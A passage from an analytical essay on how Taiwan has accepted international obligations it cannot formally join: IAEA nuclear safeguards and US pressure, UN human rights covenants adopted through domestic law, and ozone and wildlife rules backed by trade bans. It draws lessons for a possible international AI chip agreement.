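- In the summer of 1976, the United States protested about Taiwan's interest in reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Taipei declared that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing".
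- Between January and April 1977, a nuclear inspection team and an IAEA inspector detected suspicious work at INER. The State Department demanded that the institute redirect its research towards power generation, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April.
- In August and September 1978, an American team that was still monitoring INER found signs of a secret programme to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. Washington protested again.

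Taiwan conceded each time, but the Americans soon had to press it again. Burr notes that even an ally as dependent as Taiwan "tried hard to resist U.S. pressures". The Taipei Times, drawing on the same documents, reported that the pressure had worked, "though not without setbacks". Taiwan abandoned the plans in question, but the programme continued into the 1980s.

In 1987 INER began work on a hot cell, a shielded room in which technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control and can separate plutonium. NTI, a Washington nuclear-security non-profit, considers this a breach of the 1976 pledge. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director and a CIA informant, left for the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died within days. The United States pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme, and Taiwan shut the research reactor that year.

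The 1971 agreement would probably not have exposed the hot cell at that stage. A facility went on the inventory only when it contained listed equipment or material, or when Taiwan notified the IAEA that it intended to move such material there. An empty shielded room, built with equipment from outside the arrangement, could stay off the inventory until someone was ready to use it. This was a serious gap because the programme was meant to stop a few months short of a bomb.

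### The 1998 letters and the 2014 agreement

Iraq also benefited from such gaps. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that it had pursued nuclear weapons in secret, partly at sites where the IAEA was already inspecting declared material. In 1997 the agency approved a model Additional Protocol, under which governments report far more about their nuclear research and industry. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

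A state normally adopts the protocol by signing its own version with the IAEA. Taiwan could not, so on 25 March 1998 Bruno Pellaud, the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, wrote to the chairman of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council to propose that the agency apply the protocol's measures in Taiwan. The chairman accepted by letter on 26 June. According to the State Department assessment, Taiwan's nuclear power programme was the first to which the IAEA applied the measures.

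A letter was enough because Taiwan was willing to admit inspectors and the IAEA already had an agreement that allowed it to inspect. Taiwan also keeps a nuclear expert at its representative office in Vienna to deal with the agency. The Nuclear Safety Commission says this liaison work, which began in 1995, includes routine and unannounced inspections as well as "transparency visits".

The letters still left the IAEA relying heavily on Taiwan's consent. The United States and Taiwan turned the practice into a legal obligation when their 1972 cooperation agreement was about to expire. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2014), AIT and TECRO signed a replacement on 20 December 2013, and it took effect on 22 June 2014, the day the old one was due to expire. The new agreement has no end date, but either side can end it with a year's notice.

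Article 10 requires IAEA safeguards on all nuclear activities in Taiwan. An annex, the Agreed Minute, makes the old fiction binding by treating all nuclear material and equipment on the island as if the United States had transferred it under the agreement. New items for nuclear use, whether Taiwan makes or imports them, need the prior written consent of both AIT and TECRO. Article 15 declares the text a "superseding agreement" for the purposes of the 1971 safeguards agreement. Without this declaration, the IAEA would have lost the basis for most of its inspections when the old cooperation agreement expired.

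Article 7 goes beyond safeguards by barring Taiwan from having facilities for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel, producing heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium. The ban also covers private companies that act with the authorities' knowledge, and it applies only to Taiwan. Because any enrichment plant is a violation, inspectors do not have to work out what it is for.

Not all countries negotiating with Washington at the time accepted this much. Vietnam's agreement, also from 2014, includes only a political statement in the preamble that Vietnam intends to buy its fuel on international markets. South Korea and the United States disagreed so deeply about enrichment and reprocessing that they had to extend their old agreement by two years. Kerr and Nikitin describe both cases as well as Taiwan's. South Korea, like Taiwan, depends on American protection, but it is a treaty ally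 and has alternatives if one negotiation stalls. Taiwan could not simply make its own agreement with another supplier, because other suppliers traded with it through the American arrangement.

In return, AIT must try to ensure that Taiwan has a reliable supply of nuclear fuel. It also agreed in advance that Taiwan could send spent fuel to France for storage or reprocessing, which mattered because the cooling pools at two of Taiwan's power stations were running out of room. Plutonium that France separated could return to Taiwan only with written American agreement. The United States also promised not to use its powers under the agreement for commercial advantage.

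If Taiwan seriously violated the main controls or its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of everything it had transferred, paying fair market value. The United States would first have to consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if not, try to give Taiwan time to correct it. The controls continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the material remains in Taiwan and is usable, so they still matter for the island's spent fuel even though the licence of its last operating reactor expired in 2025.

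The agreement also covers what would happen if the IAEA stopped inspecting, perhaps because Beijing objected. AIT and TECRO would then have to arrange equivalent safeguards immediately, with the IAEA or between themselves. Until they did, American officials could review the design of facilities, require records, install monitoring devices and send inspectors with access to "all places and data necessary" to account for the material. Taiwan could object to a particular inspector but could not unreasonably refuse.

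The IAEA has continued to inspect Taiwan since the PRC joined the agency in 1984, and Beijing has so far not forced it to stop. In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA's director general counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force as of June 2025. That figure excludes Taiwan, which appears in a footnote as "And Taiwan, China", a name its government would not choose. The next footnote disclaims any opinion on the legal status of any country or territory.

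### What the inspectors achieved and what Washington achieved

The inspectors' clearest success before 1988 was in 1977, when an IAEA inspector was among those who noticed suspicious work at INER. Safeguards probably also made it harder to divert spent fuel without being caught. This may be one reason Taiwan aimed to be a few months from a bomb instead of building one, though that is an inference. Taiwan also had reason to fear a Chinese attack and the loss of American support if it went further.

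It took American pressure as well as IAEA inspections to stop the programme. The IAEA had little to threaten Taiwan with, whereas the United States supplied Taiwan's power reactors, sold it arms and, until the end of 1979, was bound by treaty to defend it. Taiwan's documented retreats in the 1970s followed American demands, as did the closure in 1988. The National Security Archive, which obtained the declassified papers, credits both the United States and the IAEA with discouraging Taiwan from acquiring the technology for a bomb, but the record of the 1970s suggests that the United States played the larger part.

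American pressure did not produce lasting compliance either. Taipei gave up reprocessing in 1976 and was building a hot cell eleven years later. In between, Washington needed repeated visits by its own specialists to find out whether Taiwan was complying, and by the late 1980s it also had a source inside the institute. Burr (2007), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought the case gave little reason to expect quick results from similar pressure on Iran. Taiwan depended far more on the United States than Iran did, and it still took more than a decade to stop.

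Inspections and American power worked best together. Inspectors and spies supplied evidence that Taipei could not easily dismiss, and Washington could penalize Taiwan for continuing its weapons work. If the United States had not cared about a Taiwanese bomb, the IAEA's board could have done little more than record a violation and report it to the UN, where Taiwan had no seat. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if it gave inspectors access to Taiwan but gave no government a reason to act on their findings.

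The record since 1988 is much better. According to the State Department assessment, Taiwan's programme has been "without blemish" in recent years, and the IAEA has repeatedly found no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity. More recently, Hunter, in *The changing global politics of nuclear weapons*, sees no sign that Taiwan will acquire nuclear weapons, whereas public debate in South Korea has become more open to the idea.

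StrategyPage's *China* (2004), a short item on a military news site, said that IAEA inspections and testing had uncovered weapons-related work going back to the 1980s. It concluded that Taiwan had been preparing for a nuclear weapons programme for at least two decades. But Taiwan's programme closed in 1988, so evidence of work in the 1980s is to be expected and does not show that the work continued. If the report is accurate, it does show that inspectors were able to find traces of the work many years later.

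It is hard to say how much of the improvement the stronger inspections caused. Taiwan became a democracy during the same period, so a few generals and scientists could no longer run a weapons programme with little scrutiny. Its leaders had also learned in 1988 how much Washington could find out. The Additional Protocol measures came ten years after the reactor closed, and the ban on sensitive facilities sixteen years after that. These measures did not end the old programme, but they made it harder to restart.

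The arrangement has also left some resentment. A 2019 Taipei Times opinion piece complained that the United States used its power in the 1980s to strip Taiwan of strategic capabilities, while American policy helped China become a superpower. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, whether or not Taiwan should have had a bomb. Taiwan accepted a permanent ban that does not bind the United States and that South Korea was resisting, and China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

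For other governments, the IAEA's role partly offsets a weakness of ordinary AIT–TECRO agreements, in which Taiwan makes its promise only to Washington. The inspectors answer to an international board on which China has a seat, so China does not have to rely on American assurances about what Taiwan is doing. But the board controls only the inspections. The United States decides what Taiwan may import and has the right to take material back. If Washington ever wanted Taiwan to have a nuclear deterrent, the IAEA could report what it saw, but the United States would still control the main penalties.

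## Human rights treaties adopted by domestic law

Taiwan wrote the UN's human rights treaties into its own law because it could not count on the UN to accept its ratifications. It invites foreign experts to Taipei to judge how well it complies. No foreign government has taken on the role of enforcing these treaties, whereas the United States could punish Taiwan for breaking its nuclear promises.

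### The two covenants, 1967 to 2009

The UN General Assembly adopted its two main human rights covenants on 16 December 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as fair trials, free speech and the right to life. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health and education. Shope points out in *The Adoption and Function of International Instruments* that a state can meet its economic and social duties gradually, as its resources allow, while civil and political rights apply at once.

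According to Chen, the ROC signed both covenants in 1967 but had not ratified either when it lost its UN seat. The covenants entered into force in 1976, more than four years after the ROC lost that seat, so any account that dates its signature to 1976 is wrong. Taiwan was under martial law when the government signed, and remained so until 1987. Chen calls that government's human rights commitments "window dressing".

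After Taiwan became a democracy, activists and academics pressed the government to adopt the treaties in earnest. Politicians also hoped this would win sympathy abroad and set Taiwan apart from the PRC. President Chen Shui-bian's government started with the convention on eliminating discrimination against women and sent its ratification to the UN in February 2007. The Secretary-General rejected it under Resolution 2758, as *The Problems with the Incorporation of International Human Rights Law in Taiwan* describes.

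The next president, Ma Ying-jeou, could therefore expect the Secretary-General to refuse the covenants too. On 31 March 2009 the Legislative Yuan approved them and passed a law to implement them, which Ma promulgated on 22 April. The Secretary-General refused the ratifications on 15 June, again citing Resolution 2758, but this did not affect the covenants' force inside Taiwan.

### What the Implementation Act does

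The Act gives the human rights provisions of both covenants the force of domestic law. It requires every level of government to conform to them, and anyone applying them should refer to the interpretations of the Human Rights Committee, the UN body that monitors the civil and political covenant. Those interpretations develop over time, so the Act's requirements can change without a vote in Taiwan's legislature. A law on AI chips could similarly adopt an international definition along with any later updates, though legislators might object to letting a foreign body write the definition.

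The Act also gave the government two years from 10 December 2009 to review its laws, regulations and administrative measures and correct any that conflicted with the covenants, but set no penalty for missing the deadline. Fifteen months after the two years ended, the International Group of Independent Experts' *Review of the Initial Reports of the Government of Taiwan* (2013) found that the deadline had "not been fully met" and that judges rarely invoked the covenants.

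Until 2015, when the legislature let the president promulgate some treaties without deposit, each treaty the UN refused needed a law of its own. Taiwan has used such laws for four more:

- the convention on discrimination against women, whose act took effect in January 2012
- the Convention on the Rights of the Child, in November 2014
- the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in December 2014
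- the UN Convention against Corruption, in 2015

Some old laws have also remained in force after these acts passed. At a July 2026 review of the women's convention, a member of Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission complained that some conflicting laws, including the law on eugenics and maternal health, had gone unamended for years, according to CNA's *CEDAW國際審查 人權會點出政院女閣員比率低等問題* (2026).

A treaty that Taiwan did deposit has had less effect at home, evidently because no statute set out what officials had to do. The ROC ratified the convention on racial discrimination in November 1970 and deposited the ratification while it still held China's seat. The government says the convention is already law and needs no implementing act, but also that courts cannot directly apply any of its provisions. The International Review Committee disagreed with the second point in its *Review of the Initial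 Report of the Government of Taiwan* (2024) and recommended an implementing act like the others.

### Expert reviews in Taipei

States that join the civil and political covenant report to the Human Rights Committee, whose members the parties elect. Taiwan cannot report to it, so the government set up a domestic copy of the procedure. The National Human Rights Commission's *The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)* describes the steps. The government publishes a report, foreign experts send it a list of questions, and it answers them in writing. The experts then come to Taipei for a review meeting and issue recommendations, known as concluding observations. The cycle is meant to take four years. Taiwanese campaign groups also submit reports. The first review was streamed live.

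The government chooses to invite these experts and hosts their visit. A human rights committee in the Presidential Office helped prepare the 2017 review, and the justice ministry served as organiser and secretariat in 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Completion of the International Review of the Fourth National Report*. The experts have been senior and fairly blunt, even though the government selects them. Manfred Nowak, a former UN special rapporteur on torture, chaired the first review. Eibe Riedel, a former vice chair of the UN's committee on economic and social rights, chaired one of the two panels in 2017.

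This approach might not be enough for an AI agreement, because Beijing would have little reason to trust inspectors picked by Taipei to check TSMC, however eminent they were. The nuclear inspectors in Taiwan, by contrast, answer to an agency that Taiwan does not control.

Taiwan has held four reviews of the covenants, and some of the recommendations have barely changed:

- **2013.** Ten experts asked for an independent human rights commission, the adoption of five more treaties and a criminal law against advocating racial or religious hatred. They also wanted basic labour law to cover migrant domestic workers, and an immediate halt to executions.
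- **2017.** The experts again urged a halt to executions, and criticised overcrowded prisons, as the Taipei Times reported. They wanted a comprehensive law against discrimination and a proper way of seeking indigenous peoples' consent to projects that affect them.
- **2022.** A nine-member panel, a year late because of COVID-19, repeated the advice on discrimination and hate speech. It was "extremely disappointed" by the lack of progress on the death penalty, according to the Taipei Times.
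- **2026.** Twelve experts called once more for a halt to executions. They also wanted Taiwan to clarify vaguely worded speech offences, such as spreading rumours that disturb the public, and to let people hold demonstrations by giving notice instead of seeking permission.

The government held 22 meetings to follow up on the 2013 advice, according to *COR Point 81 Follow up*. It adopted the treaties on children and disability in 2014. In 2020 it set up the human rights commission, which Nowak welcomed at the 2022 review. The convention against torture, which the experts recommended in 2013, still had no implementing act when the commission wrote its opinion for the 2026 review.

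Other recommendations have gone unfulfilled for longer. In April 2024 the International Review Committee was still asking for the hate speech law that the first panel had recommended eleven years earlier. The government said it would send an anti-discrimination bill to the legislature by the end of 2024. In June 2026 about a hundred migrant workers and supporters demonstrated in Taipei, some of them demanding equal legal protection and humane working hours for live-in carers, according to the CIVICUS Monitor's *Taiwan* (2026).

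Taiwan seems to find it easier to create a commission or adopt another treaty than to change rules that employers or voters care about. Even so, local campaigners value the reviews. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese group often critical of the government, said in its statement to the 2026 expert panel that earlier recommendations had been an "important driving force" for changes in law and policy. The reviews give such groups a public occasion every few years when ministers must explain what they have not done.

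### The death penalty

Article 6 of the civil and political covenant allows countries that have kept the death penalty to use it for "the most serious crimes", after a fair trial and with a right to seek pardon. The experts who ask Taiwan to stop all executions are therefore asking for more than the covenant requires, and Taiwan can refuse without necessarily breaking its own law. Executing a prisoner who has not yet exhausted all legal remedies is harder to defend.

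The 2013 panel called a moratorium on executions the "first and decisive step" towards abolishing the death penalty, but Taiwan executed six people seven weeks later. *Article 6 The Right to Life*, a critique by Taiwanese campaigners, complained that three years of government reports contained no plan for abolition and that officials used public support for the death penalty as an excuse. The 2026 panel made a similar complaint about officials' use of opinion polls, according to JURIST's *Taiwan dispatch* (2026). Most of the public does favour the death penalty, as officials say, but a treaty that protects people from the state is of limited use to prisoners if the state follows it only when voters agree.

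In September 2024, in a case that covered 37 death row prisoners, the Constitutional Court upheld the death penalty, but only for the worst instances of the most serious offences and only after the most rigorous procedure. The judges must be unanimous, and the defendant must have a lawyer and an oral hearing in the final appeal. Courts cannot impose the sentence on people whose mental disability reduces their responsibility or makes them unfit for trial. The court gave the government two years to amend criminal procedure, as JURIST's *Taiwan constitutional court upholds death penalty for serious crimes* (2024) reported.

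Four months later, in January 2025, Taiwan executed Huang Lin-kai for murder, its first execution in five years (Yeh, 2025, *Why does Taiwan still have the death penalty?*). Huang had an appeal pending, and his lawyer had raised concerns about his mental health, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Taiwan 2025*. The Constitutional Court dismissed an appeal from Huang on 7 April, almost three months after his death, saying it had no jurisdiction. That same month, the government changed its rules to permit executions while a retrial or a constitutional case is under way. Amnesty considers this a violation of both international safeguards and the 2024 judgment.

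The judgment has helped some prisoners. By April 2026 the Prosecutor General had filed extraordinary appeals, which ask the Supreme Court to correct a legal error in a final verdict, in five cases. One came too late for Ou-Yang Jung, who had died in prison in January. In September 34 people remained on death row, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a list kept by the anti-death-penalty group Hands Off Cain.

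Legislators then extended the death penalty to repeat drug-drivers who kill someone. A KMT legislator announced the plan on 7 October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT lawmaker to propose tougher penalties for drug-impaired driving* (2026), and the opposition majority passed such a law on 30 October. It allows death, life imprisonment or at least ten years in prison, where the cabinet had proposed five to twelve years, the KMT's Hung Meng-kai said in Yam News's report on the vote (2026). The DPP complained that its members saw the text only just before voting. Its spokesperson supported heavier sentences and objected mainly to the rushed procedure (Newtalk, 2026).

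The new offence looks hard to reconcile with the covenant. The Human Rights Committee limits "the most serious crimes" to crimes of extreme gravity involving intentional killing, and a drugged driver who kills someone usually did not intend to. The Implementation Act requires Taiwan's authorities to refer to the committee's interpretations, but a majority still voted for the offence five months after the experts left Taipei.

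### Whom the promise binds

A court sentencing a driver under the October law would have to decide how the covenants rank against statutes, which Taiwan's legal scholars have debated since 2009. According to Chen, some scholars give the covenants the same rank as any statute. The ordinary rules for conflicting statutes would then apply, under which a later law overrides an earlier one and a specific law overrides a general one. The driving law would prevail under both rules.

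Many scholars argue that the covenants must outrank ordinary statutes, because the Act required the government to bring all other law into line with them. The 2013 experts agreed, but accepted that the constitution ranks above the covenants. This argument is reasonable for the laws Taiwan already had in 2009. It is weaker for later laws, because the Act does not expressly forbid the legislature to depart from the covenants, and the legislature can repeal the Act by simple majority.

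Chen tries to avoid this weakness by locating the obligation outside the Act. On this view, Taiwan made a sovereign commitment when it completed every step of ratification within its power, and other governments cannot undo that commitment by refusing its ratification documents. The commitment binds the legislature as well as the cabinet and the courts, so it should prevail over any conflicting statute. Chen also wants the Constitutional Court to protect the covenants through Article 22 of the constitution, which broadly covers freedoms the constitution does not list. A simple majority could not then override them.

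The court has moved a little in this direction. By Chen's count, 25 of its more than 800 decisions up to the end of 2023 cited international law, and most of those treated it as persuasive, not binding. The 2024 death penalty judgment set limits similar to the covenant's but based them on Taiwan's constitution. This protects prisoners better than the Act does, because legislators cannot overturn a constitutional ruling by statute. Chen's argument would offer less support for a chip agreement, since it gives constitutional status to human rights but not to treaties on trade or the economy.

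Whether Taiwan has obligations to other countries is a separate dispute. *The Problems with the Incorporation of International Human Rights Law in Taiwan* observes that the covenants have "never been operative in Taiwan" as treaties, so its first report never had a legal due date. It also suggests that Taiwan may have bound itself by a unilateral act, as France did over nuclear tests. Tsai argues that international human rights law must apply to unrecognized governments, because otherwise the people living under them would lose protection over a diplomatic quarrel in which they may have had no say.

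Tsai gives a good reason why the law should apply to Taiwan, and Chen gives a good reason why Taiwan's courts should hold legislators to the promise. Neither shows that the parties to the covenants have accepted Taiwan as a party, and the UN's refusal in 2009 is strong evidence that they have not. A unilateral promise is the most plausible basis for an international obligation, because Taiwan ratified the covenants publicly and has reported on its compliance since. Still, a prisoner in Taipei cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee and in practice has to rely on Taiwan's courts.

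If Taiwan adopted an AI agreement only through an implementation act, its legislature could weaken the agreement by a vote like the one in October. Foreign governments might protest, but they would have no treaty with Taiwan to invoke. TSMC would also have far more influence over such a vote than 34 prisoners on death row.

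## Ozone and wildlife rules followed under threat of trade bans

Foreign governments that have no treaty with Taiwan can still refuse to trade with it. In the early 1990s Taiwan faced this threat over chemicals that damage the ozone layer and over medicines made from rhinoceros horn and tiger bone. It tightened its rules on both, although it could not join the treaties that covered them.

### The Montreal Protocol's rules for outsiders

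The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, aerosols, foams and solvents. A phase-out would achieve little if production simply moved to countries outside the treaty, so Article 4 restricts trade with "any State not party":

- From 1990, parties had to stop importing CFCs from such a state.
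- From 1993, they had to stop exporting CFCs to it.
- They also had to ban imports of listed products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, unless they had objected to the list.
- They had to consider banning goods made with CFCs that no longer contain any.

*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for the negotiations on a plastics treaty, gives two reasons for such clauses. They encourage outsiders to join and stop them from benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, thinks the threat to trade helps explain why so many countries joined the Protocol.

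Under Article 4(8), a meeting of the parties can exempt a non-party state from the trade bans if it finds that the state fully complies with the Protocol's controls and has submitted data to prove it. The state must also comply with Article 4, which means refusing to trade with other non-parties. In November 1992 the parties created a temporary version of this exemption. *Decision IV/17C*, published by the UN Environment Programme, allowed any non-party state to qualify provisionally by declaring its compliance and sending supporting data by 31 March 1993.

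The trade bans threatened Taiwan's electronics exporters. Electronics factories commonly used CFC-113, one of the controlled chemicals, to wash soldering residue off circuit boards. If other governments treated Taiwan as a non-party, its factories would lose foreign supplies of CFC-113 in 1993. Computers were not on the list of products containing CFCs, but a ban on goods made with CFCs, even if they contained none, could have covered much of what Taiwan sold abroad.

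The parties dropped that idea in November 1993. UNEP's *Decision V/17* calls such a ban "not feasible" at that stage and asks for regular reviews. A clean circuit board shows no obvious sign of which solvent washed it, so customs officers would have struggled to enforce a ban. Until that decision, Taiwanese companies could not know whether their largest markets would stay open to boards washed with CFCs.

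### A state, a province or neither

The parties discussed Taiwan, without naming it, at their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992), an observer from a non-governmental organisation announced a 30 percent cut in CFCs in "one area of one country" and asked the parties to record its data. A government representative objected that the area was a province of his country, which had already joined the Protocol on the province's behalf. He said the province should send its figures to the national government, which would add them to its own.

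The two speakers were almost certainly from Taiwan and China. The list of organisations at the meeting includes Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), the government-backed institute that had helped set up TSMC five years earlier. British officials later complained about a public statement Taiwan made there.

Britain had a commercial interest in the matter because Hong Kong, then a British colony, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production facilities on the island. During the Copenhagen meeting, British diplomats quietly explored two ways to apply the Protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. The parties could take a formal decision under their general power to advance the treaty's aims, or reach an informal understanding about Article 4. According to the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone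 Layer* (1993), a letter to Britain's mission in Brussels, Taiwan's public statement ended both efforts because Beijing could no longer let the matter pass quietly.

The parties could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority, as Hogwood (1993) pointed out in *Montreal Protocol*, a Foreign Office minute. But they feared that China might leave, and its CFC production mattered far more to the ozone layer than Taiwan's. Britain's environment department regarded China's participation as "the jewel in the crown", and several European governments wanted to avoid anything that Beijing would reject.

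This left conflicting readings of Taiwan's position. In China's view, Taiwan was already bound as a province, so no trade ban applied, but its data had to go through Beijing. The European Commission considered Taiwan a non-party, because the European regulation that implemented Article 4 referred to "non-Parties" rather than states. On that reading, European countries would have to stop trading CFCs with Taiwan until a meeting of the parties exempted it. Barrett, a Foreign Office legal adviser, warned in a 1993 minute, *Montreal Protocol*, that this could become an "unliftable ban".

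The US State Department preferred to read Article 4 literally, and Britain decided to do the same. The article restricts trade with a "State", and neither government recognised Taiwan as one, so the restrictions did not apply. Barrett considered this reading legitimate but not fully consistent with the Protocol's environmental aims. Hogwood admitted that Britain also gave up leverage by adopting it, since Britain could tell Taiwan that it expected compliance but would find this hard to enforce.

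Britain then lobbied for matching wording in European law. By June 1993 a draft regulation used "any State not party" in most of the relevant articles, and the final version, *Council Regulation (EC) No 3093/94* (1994), defines a "State not Party to the Protocol". This suited Britain, although the wording alone does not prove that the Commission had changed its mind about Taiwan. New Zealand's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Act 1993* (1993) instead banned bulk exports to any "country" that had neither joined nor won an exemption, and let the foreign minister certify that a particular country was not covered. Whether a ban applied to a Taiwanese buyer of CFCs could therefore depend on the exporting country, and the same could happen to a chip company if governments worded a non-party clause for AI chips as loosely.

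### Compliance without acceptance

The parties have apparently never accepted Taiwan's compliance. In November 1993 they confirmed that the trade restrictions applied to all non-parties. They extended the temporary exemption for only four countries, which UNEP's *Decision V/3* names as Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists later decisions on countries including Tajikistan and Bolivia, but no title mentions Taiwan. By the end of 1995, according to Victor, a committee of the parties had considered data from 22 states seeking exemptions and had found 13 of them satisfactory. Taiwan also faced the problem that Article 4(8) exempts only states, so granting it an exemption would have implied that it was one.

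Taiwan followed the Protocol anyway. By 2010 it had ended its consumption (production plus imports minus exports) of CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. Importers of the remaining controlled chemicals need a permit and a quota. Taiwan told the WTO that it needs this system to comply with the Protocol. A May 2007 regulation bans imports of a list of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the WTO notification *Chinese Taipei #5967 (v.1)*, which uses Taiwan's name in that organisation.

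Taiwan's later controls cover HCFCs, which replaced CFCs and do less damage to the ozone layer. The *HCFCs Consumption Management Regulations* (2017) set a consumption limit of zero from 2030, the Montreal Protocol's deadline for developed countries. In June 2025 the environment ministry published a draft that would move the zero limit forward to January 2026, according to ChemRadar's *Taiwan Revises HCFCs Management Regulations, Aims for Zero Consumption by 2026* (2025).

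Taiwan has been less ambitious about HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added them to the Protocol in 2016. Taiwan's HFC emissions rose from the equivalent of 373,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2011 to 1,555,000 tonnes in 2022. Its new rules hold consumption at a baseline from 2026, then cut it to 90 percent of that level in 2029, 70 percent in 2035, 50 percent in 2040 and 20 percent in 2045, according to ChemRadar's *Taiwan, China to Fully Regulate 18 Hydrofluorocarbons Starting 2025*. From 2029, these steps match the Protocol's schedule for China and most other developing countries. Developed countries must cut much faster. A party cannot simply choose the slower schedule, but Taiwan has not been assigned to either group.

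Taiwan has also copied Article 4 by allowing trade in HCFCs only with "states or regions" that comply with the Protocol. That wording avoids the question that divided London and Brussels.

The threat of a trade ban probably made Taiwan act faster at first. ITRI reported the 30 percent cut about five weeks before the parties' export ban was due to begin, when Taiwan could not know which reading of Article 4 would prevail. The threat explains less of Taiwan's later action, since Taiwan kept tightening its controls long after the US and British governments had concluded that the ban did not apply. By then foreign manufacturers were switching to substitutes, so Taiwanese companies had little commercial reason to stay with CFCs. The government also wanted a reputation for meeting international standards.

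### The wildlife ban of 1994

The link between penalty and response is easier to see in the wildlife case. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) bans commercial trade in rhinoceroses, tigers and their parts. Taiwan was not a member, and its shops sold rhino horn and tiger bone for traditional medicine. In 1992 the CITES Standing Committee, which acts for the members between their conferences, told Taiwan to end the horn trade or risk sanctions.

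The United States could act on this under a domestic law, the Pelly Amendment. If the Interior Secretary certifies that a foreign country's nationals are weakening a conservation agreement through trade, even trade that is legal there, the president may ban imports from that country. The law applies even if the country has not joined the agreement. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt certified both Taiwan and China on 7 September 1993. Clinton (1993) gave both until March 1994 to show "measurable, verifiable, and substantial progress".

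Only China did enough to avoid a ban. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Rhinoceros and Tiger Trade by China and Taiwan*, Clinton (1994) credited China with gathering up stocks, prosecuting traders and publicising the law. Taiwan had asked owners to register their stocks voluntarily and found only a third of what they declared in 1990. A bill to make registration compulsory was still in the Legislative Yuan, and Clinton called passing it the most pressing step. On 11 April 1994 he announced a ban on wildlife imports from Taiwan, the first trade sanctions under the Pelly Amendment.

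The ban took effect in August. It covered reptile-leather shoes and handbags, coral jewellery, frogs' legs, aquarium fish and feathers, according to Clinton's (1994) *Memorandum on Imposition of Prohibitions Pursuant to Section 8(a)(4)*. Taiwanese officials expected losses of up to $10 million a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to Ban Taiwan's Wildlife Products*. Animal People's *Saving marine mammals and tigers* put the affected trade at $20 million a year, out of $23.5 billion in Taiwanese sales to the United States in 1993, and called the sanctions "more a message than a lever". But Clinton's letter had also pointed out that the law allowed wider bans, which could have cost Taiwan far more.

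The Legislative Yuan amended the *Wildlife Conservation Law* (1989) on 29 October 1994, less than seven months after Clinton's announcement. Owners of protected wildlife products now had to register them with local authorities and report changes. Illegal trade in protected species carried six months to five years in prison, a fine of NT$300,000 to NT$1.5 million, or both. People who made a living from it faced at least a year in prison.

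Clinton lifted the ban at the end of June 1995. (The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Termination of the Pelly Amendment Certification of Taiwan* (1997) lists the amendments among the steps Taiwan took after that date, but the law itself dates them to October 1994.) American experts trained Taiwanese officers, and Taiwan built a forensic laboratory for wildlife products. In September 1996, Babbitt announced the end of the certification. By then there was a "marked absence" of rhino and tiger parts in Taiwan's shops, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Taiwan Helps Protect Endangered Species; Interior Secretary Removes Certification* (1996).

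Babbitt said the sanctions had worked, but he was defending his own administration's policy, and the bill was already in the legislature when Clinton announced the ban. The earlier threats had probably helped get the bill introduced, and the ban gave legislators a reason to finish work on it.

### Is it fair to penalise an excluded government?

Taiwan is outside these treaties because their members will not admit it. Cheng (2017), in *Taiwan's Participation in Global Climate Regime*, calls it "rejected rather than reluctant" and describes a gap between its rights and its obligations in international affairs. A penalty meant to push outsiders into joining makes no sense against a government that is not allowed to join. Taiwan also has to follow rules that it cannot vote on. When the parties at Copenhagen moved the developed countries' deadline for ending CFCs from 2000 to 1996, Taiwan's ITRI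 attended as an observer.

But a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whether or not the UN recognises the government that allowed its release. If Taiwan had been exempt from the trade bans whatever it did, companies could have moved production there and undercut competitors who obeyed the Protocol. This is a good reason to penalise Taiwan if it fails to control CFCs, but not to penalise it for its legal status.

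In February 1993, Fletcher, an official in Britain's trade department, argued that countries could restrict trade with Taiwan if its policy on CFCs fell short. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set world trade rules at the time, let governments restrict trade to protect life or health if they did not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same conditions. Fletcher counted a government's CFC policy as one of those conditions, so countries already restricting trade with others for the same failing would have to restrict trade with Taiwan too. The Protocol did not require these restrictions, however, so countries would be imposing them on their own authority.

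Fletcher's approach answers much of the fairness objection, provided someone is willing to judge what Taiwan does. The ozone treaty had a procedure for this, but its members would not use it for Taiwan. In the wildlife case, American and CITES delegations visited Taiwan, the US government told Taiwan what it had to change, and Clinton lifted the ban after Taiwan had made the main changes.

Premier Lien Chan still called the ban "selective" and said that Washington had ignored Taiwan's conservation work. Clinton's stated reasons for treating China differently concerned enforcement, not status. But the United States had much more to lose from a trade dispute with China than with Taiwan, and because it alone decided whom to punish, it is hard to be sure that trade interests did not influence the decision.

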